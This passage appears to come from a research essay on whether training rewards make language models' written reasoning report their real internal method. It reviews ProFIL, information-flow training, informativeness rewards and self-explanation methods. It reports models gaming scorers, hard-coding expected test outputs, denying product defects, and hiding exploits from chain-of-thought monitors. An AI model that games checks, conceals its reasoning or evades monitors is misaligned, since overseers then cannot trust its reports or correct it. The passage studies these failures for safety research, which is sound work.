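None of these experiments directly tests whether a model's written steps report its real method or only make it look as if the model used the canonical one. They compare the scorer's rewards with the correctness of the answers, but don't check the written steps against the computation that produced them. A model that writes "Thank you" in reply to an algebra problem is gaming the scorer, but it is not pretending to use the canonical method.

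The experiments show that training can quickly exaggerate a scorer's preferences, sometimes within a few dozen updates. If a scorer gives even slightly higher marks to familiar steps, training would probably exaggerate that preference too. This would be much harder to notice than an empty reply, because the model would write sound textbook mathematics and reach the right answer, and both its reward and its accuracy would look good.

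For the same reason, remedies for gaming may do nothing about performing. Known answers and better error detection both expose bad solutions, but they don't distinguish the canonical solution to 3 + 5 modulo 7 from an accurate report of rotation, because both are correct. *Drop the Act* (2026) also points out that a step can be correct even if the model wrote it after committing to its answer.

Claims that step rewards improve faithfulness also depend on what faithfulness means. *GRACE* (2026) trained models to reason about supplied documents. In the smallest model, rewarding only the final result lowered one judge's faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each step raised faithfulness and improved the results. Faithfulness here means that the documents support each step, and the judges were language models reading the text. This is useful, especially for anyone relying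 on the documents, but a model's steps could have this property without matching its internal method.

A direct test would need a model known to add by rotation and able, at least sometimes, to describe doing so. Researchers could train copies of it with different graders, then use causal interventions to check whether each copy still rotates. A copy that still rotated but had stopped mentioning angles would have learned to write steps it doesn't use. If altering a copy's written 8 changed its answer, that copy would have learned to use the canonical steps.

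## Rewards aimed at accurate reports

A step grader gives two models the same reward for the same solutions, even if only one of them is describing its real method. In 2026, several research groups tried training signals based on something other than whether each step is correct. Most describe their goal as faithfulness or as monitorability, meaning how well a reader can tell from the text what the model will do. Their signals reward quite different properties, most of which would not help distinguish a report of rotation from a textbook account.

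### Stopping once the answer is settled

Models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. ProFIL, the training method in *Drop the Act*, discourages this. The researchers first stop a base model after each step of its solutions and make it answer at once. Write y₁ to y_T for the steps, F for the forced answer and a* for the correct one. The model's commitment point is

c = min{ t : F(x, y₁, …, y_t) = a* }

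Every step after the commitment point c counts as "theater", so the theater share of a solution with T steps is (T − c) / (T − 1). A ten-step solution with its commitment point at step 4 has a theater share of 6/9, or 0.67.

The researchers use these labels to train a probe on the base model's activations, then freeze the probe. During reinforcement learning, the model in training writes solutions and a frozen copy of the base model reads them. The probe scores each step from the copy's activations. A correct solution receives a reward only if the average score across its steps is below a threshold.

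On programming problems, the probe flagged 26.7% of an 8-billion-parameter model's solutions after ordinary training and 7.6% after ProFIL. A GPT-4.1 judge that did not see the probe's scores rated 49% of solutions as faithful after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL. A length penalty shortened the text more than ProFIL did but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, so brevity alone does not explain the result.

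Other results are weaker. On GSM8K, the reported reduction of about 100% is a drop from three flagged solutions in 500 to none. In programming, ProFIL reached a higher peak accuracy during training than the ordinarily trained model (37% against 30%), but its final version solved fewer of the test problems (18.3% against 21.4%). Each figure comes from a single training run.

A model that adds 47 and 38 in one forward pass has the answer before it writes anything. By ProFIL's definition, everything it writes after the first step is theater, whether the steps describe column addition or rotating angles. The ideal solution under that definition would be only "85", which avoids a false account of the method but doesn't report the real one.

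Like ordinary step graders, ProFIL is also limited to scoring from the problem and the written solution, because its probe reads a frozen copy of the model. *Drop the Act* acknowledges that its measure concerns timing and leaves open whether the written steps caused the answer.

### Making the answer depend on the text

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* targets the written steps' role in producing the answer. Call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. The paper sets three conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

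- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low, so someone who has read the text has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost nothing to what the text already reveals about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the text changes the answer.

Text can meet the first condition without the third. If a model copies 85 from a hint and then writes a calculation ending in 85, a reader can work out the answer from the calculation, but the model didn't need it.

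This method still rewards correct answers or passed tests, but it changes how the reward alters the network's weights. The researchers tried four versions. "Update mask" stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the update is calculated, so information from the prompt has to reach the answer through the written reasoning. "Gradient mask" leaves that calculation alone but prevents the update from strengthening the direct connection between prompt and answer. "CoT Gradient" lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to weight changes. FACT disturbs the prompt's internal representation during the update, which makes the prompt a less dependable source.

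In the first experiment, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess, usually without mentioning it. All four versions made the model mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

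The researchers then altered the guess in either the prompt or the model's written reasoning, and measured which change affected the answer more. After ordinary training, the prompt mattered more. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the written reasoning mattered about as much as the prompt, or more. This is better evidence than the mentions alone, since a model could learn to mention a hint without changing how it uses the hint.

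Training models to reveal a shortcut did not always stop them from using it. In the second experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. Under every training method, they learned to write programs that listed the expected answers. They almost never revealed this in their reasoning after ordinary training, but did so much more often after training with CoT Gradient, Update mask or FACT. Only about 32% of the programs passed hidden tests.

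To estimate dependence without designing a hint for every task, the researchers calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token. With g_t as the sensitivity for token t, the chain of thought's share is

Σ g_t over the chain of thought / Σ g_t over all tokens

If the total is 2 for the prompt, 6 for the chain of thought and 2 for the answer, the chain of thought's share is 0.6. This measure correctly ranked two models whose reasoning acknowledged hints at different rates. Another measure, based on how much the answer changed when the model could not see its reasoning, ranked them in the wrong order. The researchers describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive tests of what happens inside a network.

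If this training worked perfectly on 3 + 5 modulo 7, the model's answer would depend on whichever solution it wrote, the textbook one or the one about angles. The training doesn't favor either solution. If the aim is for people to approve the method a model uses, making the model rely on the textbook steps may be good enough, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn what the model was doing before the training.

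### Text that predicts the output

A third approach rewards a chain of thought for being informative about what the model does next. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues) combined this reward with others during reinforcement learning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) later used it alone in a separate training stage, which needs neither correct answers nor a monitor's verdicts.

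The model writes n solutions to the same prompt x. Solution i has a chain of thought z_i and an output o_i of |o_i| tokens. Its reward is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

The first term is high when the model's own reasoning makes its output likely. The second is high when the reasoning from any of the n solutions would have made that output likely. Suppose there are four solutions, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.3 after the reasoning in each of the other three solutions. The average is 0.45, so the reward is log(0.9/0.45), or 0.69.

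Capping the reward for more informative texts concentrates training on the least informative ones. A penalty also keeps the model's output after any text close to what the original model would have produced after the same text. Without it, a model could raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings.

One test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor.

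| | Before | After, without the penalty | After, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Correct solutions | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can improve. In *revelation*, it behaves as before, but its text now shows what it is doing. In *replacement*, its reasoning and behaviour both change. They tested this by combining reasoning from either the original or the trained version of the Qwen model with the other version's way of writing code. Most of the gain in correct solutions came from replacement, because the original model would also have written correct code after the trained model's reasoning.

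Only revelation resembles reporting an existing method, and the reward doesn't favour it. Replacement can still be very welcome, as it was here. In a separate test, a customer-service model denied product defects in 55.6% of the relevant conversations before training and 24.5% after. The share of denials that the monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

For easy arithmetic, the reward is near zero whatever reasoning the model gives. If a model always answers 85, that output has a probability near 1 after any text, so both logarithms are near zero. A description of column addition therefore gets almost no reward, and neither does an accurate description of the model's use of angles. Anwar and colleagues point out that on harder problems, text can be informative simply because it contains part of the output or explains it after the fact. They worried that training might push models to copy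 the output into their reasoning, but did not see this happen.

Informative reasoning can also have little influence on the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that higher monitorability often went with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Attention is an imperfect measure of influence, but the finding is a reason to distinguish how informative the reasoning is from how much the answer depends on it.

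### Learning to describe activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, come closer to rewarding an accurate report. They run experiments on a target model and use the results as the correct explanations. They then train a second model, the explainer, to reproduce those explanations. The explainer often starts as a copy of the target, which doesn't change during training. It learns by imitation and gets no reward for finding a good explanation by trial and error.

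The explainers learned to answer three kinds of question:

- **What activates this feature?** The features come from a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B. If one is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The correct descriptions come from a public collection of automatically written labels.
- **What happens if part of the activations changes?** The target completes "Paris is the capital of", but with some activations taken from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
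- **What happens without part of the prompt?** The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts its answer with the hint removed.

For the first two, the explainer receives the relevant activations directly, in place of an ordinary input token. When a user asks a chatbot "how did you get that?", nothing in the chatbot's input identifies the part of its computation it should describe.

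The table shows how well different explainers described Llama 3.1 8B. For unseen features, a language model judged how closely the explainer's descriptions matched the correct descriptions. Complete activations have no correct description, so another model used the explainer's text to predict where in a passage the pattern would be strong. The score is the correlation between this prediction and the real pattern, multiplied by 100.

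| Explainer | Unseen features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, better version | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with no explanation training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. Llama explained itself better than Qwen or a much larger Llama explained it, and it learned from fewer examples. When Qwen was the target, Qwen predicted the exact effect of changed activations 64.0% of the time, and Llama did so 54.1% of the time. For the effect of removing hints, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% on the first task and 8.9% on the second.

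But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, explained Llama 3.1 8B as well as that model explained itself. Li and colleagues suggest that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other. "Privileged access" may therefore mean mostly that the explainer starts with internal representations compatible with the target's, which is useful but falls short of a model observing its own thinking.

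### Telling rotation from the textbook account

In this example, a model always finds 3 + 5 modulo 7 by rotation and does not yet use the text it writes. The table compares how each kind of training would treat a textbook solution and an accurate description of the model's angles.

| Property | Training | Textbook steps | Accurate description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | ProFIL | Theater after the first step | Theater after the first step |
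| Dependence | *Faithfulness as Information Flow* | Become load-bearing if training succeeds | Becomes load-bearing if training succeeds |
| Informativeness | Anwar and colleagues | Reward near zero | Reward near zero |
| Description of internals | Li and colleagues | Can be marked wrong | Can be marked right |

Only training on descriptions of internals compares what the model writes with measurements from the network that did the calculation, but the result depends on which measurements the researchers choose. Li and colleagues did not study arithmetic, but if a model doing addition were asked what activates a feature, it might answer "numbers ending in 6", which fits both column addition and Haiku's real method.

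Questions about interventions could be a better test of whether a report is accurate. In the earlier example with modulus 7, the correct answer is 1. If researchers kept only the circle with frequency 1, the next-highest-scoring answers would be 0 and 2. If they kept only the circle with frequency 2, the next-highest would be 4 and 5. A person could predict these results from an accurate report of the rotation method, but not from "3 + 5 = 8, and 8 − 7 = 1".

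The accurate account of a model's method is sometimes the more ordinary one. For Llama's month arithmetic, interventions by Feucht and colleagues support "add, then convert", though an explainer might plausibly claim that the model rotates through the months. A grader using such experiments would have no built-in preference for strange explanations.

Changing only the model's inputs is a weaker test. Counterfactual simulation training, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* lists among earlier approaches, rewards reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first would respond to altered inputs. Rotation and textbook addition give the same answer to all 49 addition questions modulo 7, so the second model could predict the first's answers perfectly from either explanation. Changing the inputs could still distinguish methods that fail on different inputs.

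### When the measure becomes the reward

Any of these measures could become less trustworthy once a model is trained against it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found in 2025 that models can learn to hide thoughts that a monitor penalises. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a similar result from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put pressure on the model's thoughts, the share of its exploits that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the thoughts, mentions stayed roughly constant.

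A reward can make a model's written reasoning less legible even if it doesn't target honesty. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a task in which a model tracks a series of coin flips. A length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty.

The newer methods have some protection. After training, ProFIL's researchers used forced answers to label fresh programming solutions, and the frozen probe still separated the two kinds perfectly. Anwar and colleagues' penalty discourages private codes. Neither safeguard would detect a switch to sound textbook steps that the model doesn't use, because neither counts this as a fault.

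Training a model to describe its own internals creates another problem, since the training can change what the model is supposed to describe. Li and colleagues avoid this by keeping the target of the descriptions fixed. Developers who wanted the deployed model to report on itself would have to repeat the measurements as its weights changed. Li and colleagues also suggest the reverse, training a model's behaviour to match its explanations. If a network's explanation of its arithmetic includes carrying, for example, that could mean training it to carry.

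Most evaluations also rely on stand-ins for an accurate report, such as a judge's opinion of the text or a monitor's ability to predict behaviour. These stand-ins can disagree even about monitorability, a narrower goal than accuracy. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three training methods with two scores. It found that both scores generally improved but could support different conclusions on individual tasks.

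The word "faithful" adds to the confusion because in a method called FaithRL, as in GRACE, it means agreement with the source text. A textbook solution that uses the quantities in the problem would count as faithful in this sense, regardless of how the model found the answer. Someone comparing two methods that are both said to improve faithfulness therefore needs to check whether either one examines the network's internals.

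### Reports that people can read

An accurate report may be too unfamiliar for a person to grade. A full account of even a small rotation network involves several frequencies and the weights of hundreds of neurons, so a grader would need a summary in familiar terms that omits most of this detail but is still true.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that tries to translate activations into text automatically. It trains one copy of the model being studied to describe an activation in text, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

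This method needs no human labels, and the descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models tested, including 3.5 Haiku. During safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers used other methods to corroborate such findings, because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful.

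For 36 + 59, a useful translation of Haiku's activations might be "the total is near 92 and ends in 5." But "carry the 1" would also earn the reward if the second copy had learned to turn that phrase back into the right activation. This is the same problem as with the direct translator and the human simulator. Each description also covers the network's state at only one point, so someone would still have to work out how one state leads to the next.

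Developers already use tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to account for all of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. The team has found it more practical to translate activations into text, and some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models use this method. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Using them as a reward would probably be riskier still, because training would favour any behaviour they wrongly approve.

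The need for accurate reports is growing, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For now, Li and colleagues recommend checking a model's descriptions of itself against direct experiments whenever the stakes are high. A person could do this even if the model's method were unfamiliar. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the grader would only have to compare the rival answers the report predicts with those that appear when researchers remove a circle. However, the researchers would first have to find the circles, which can be difficult even in a small network.
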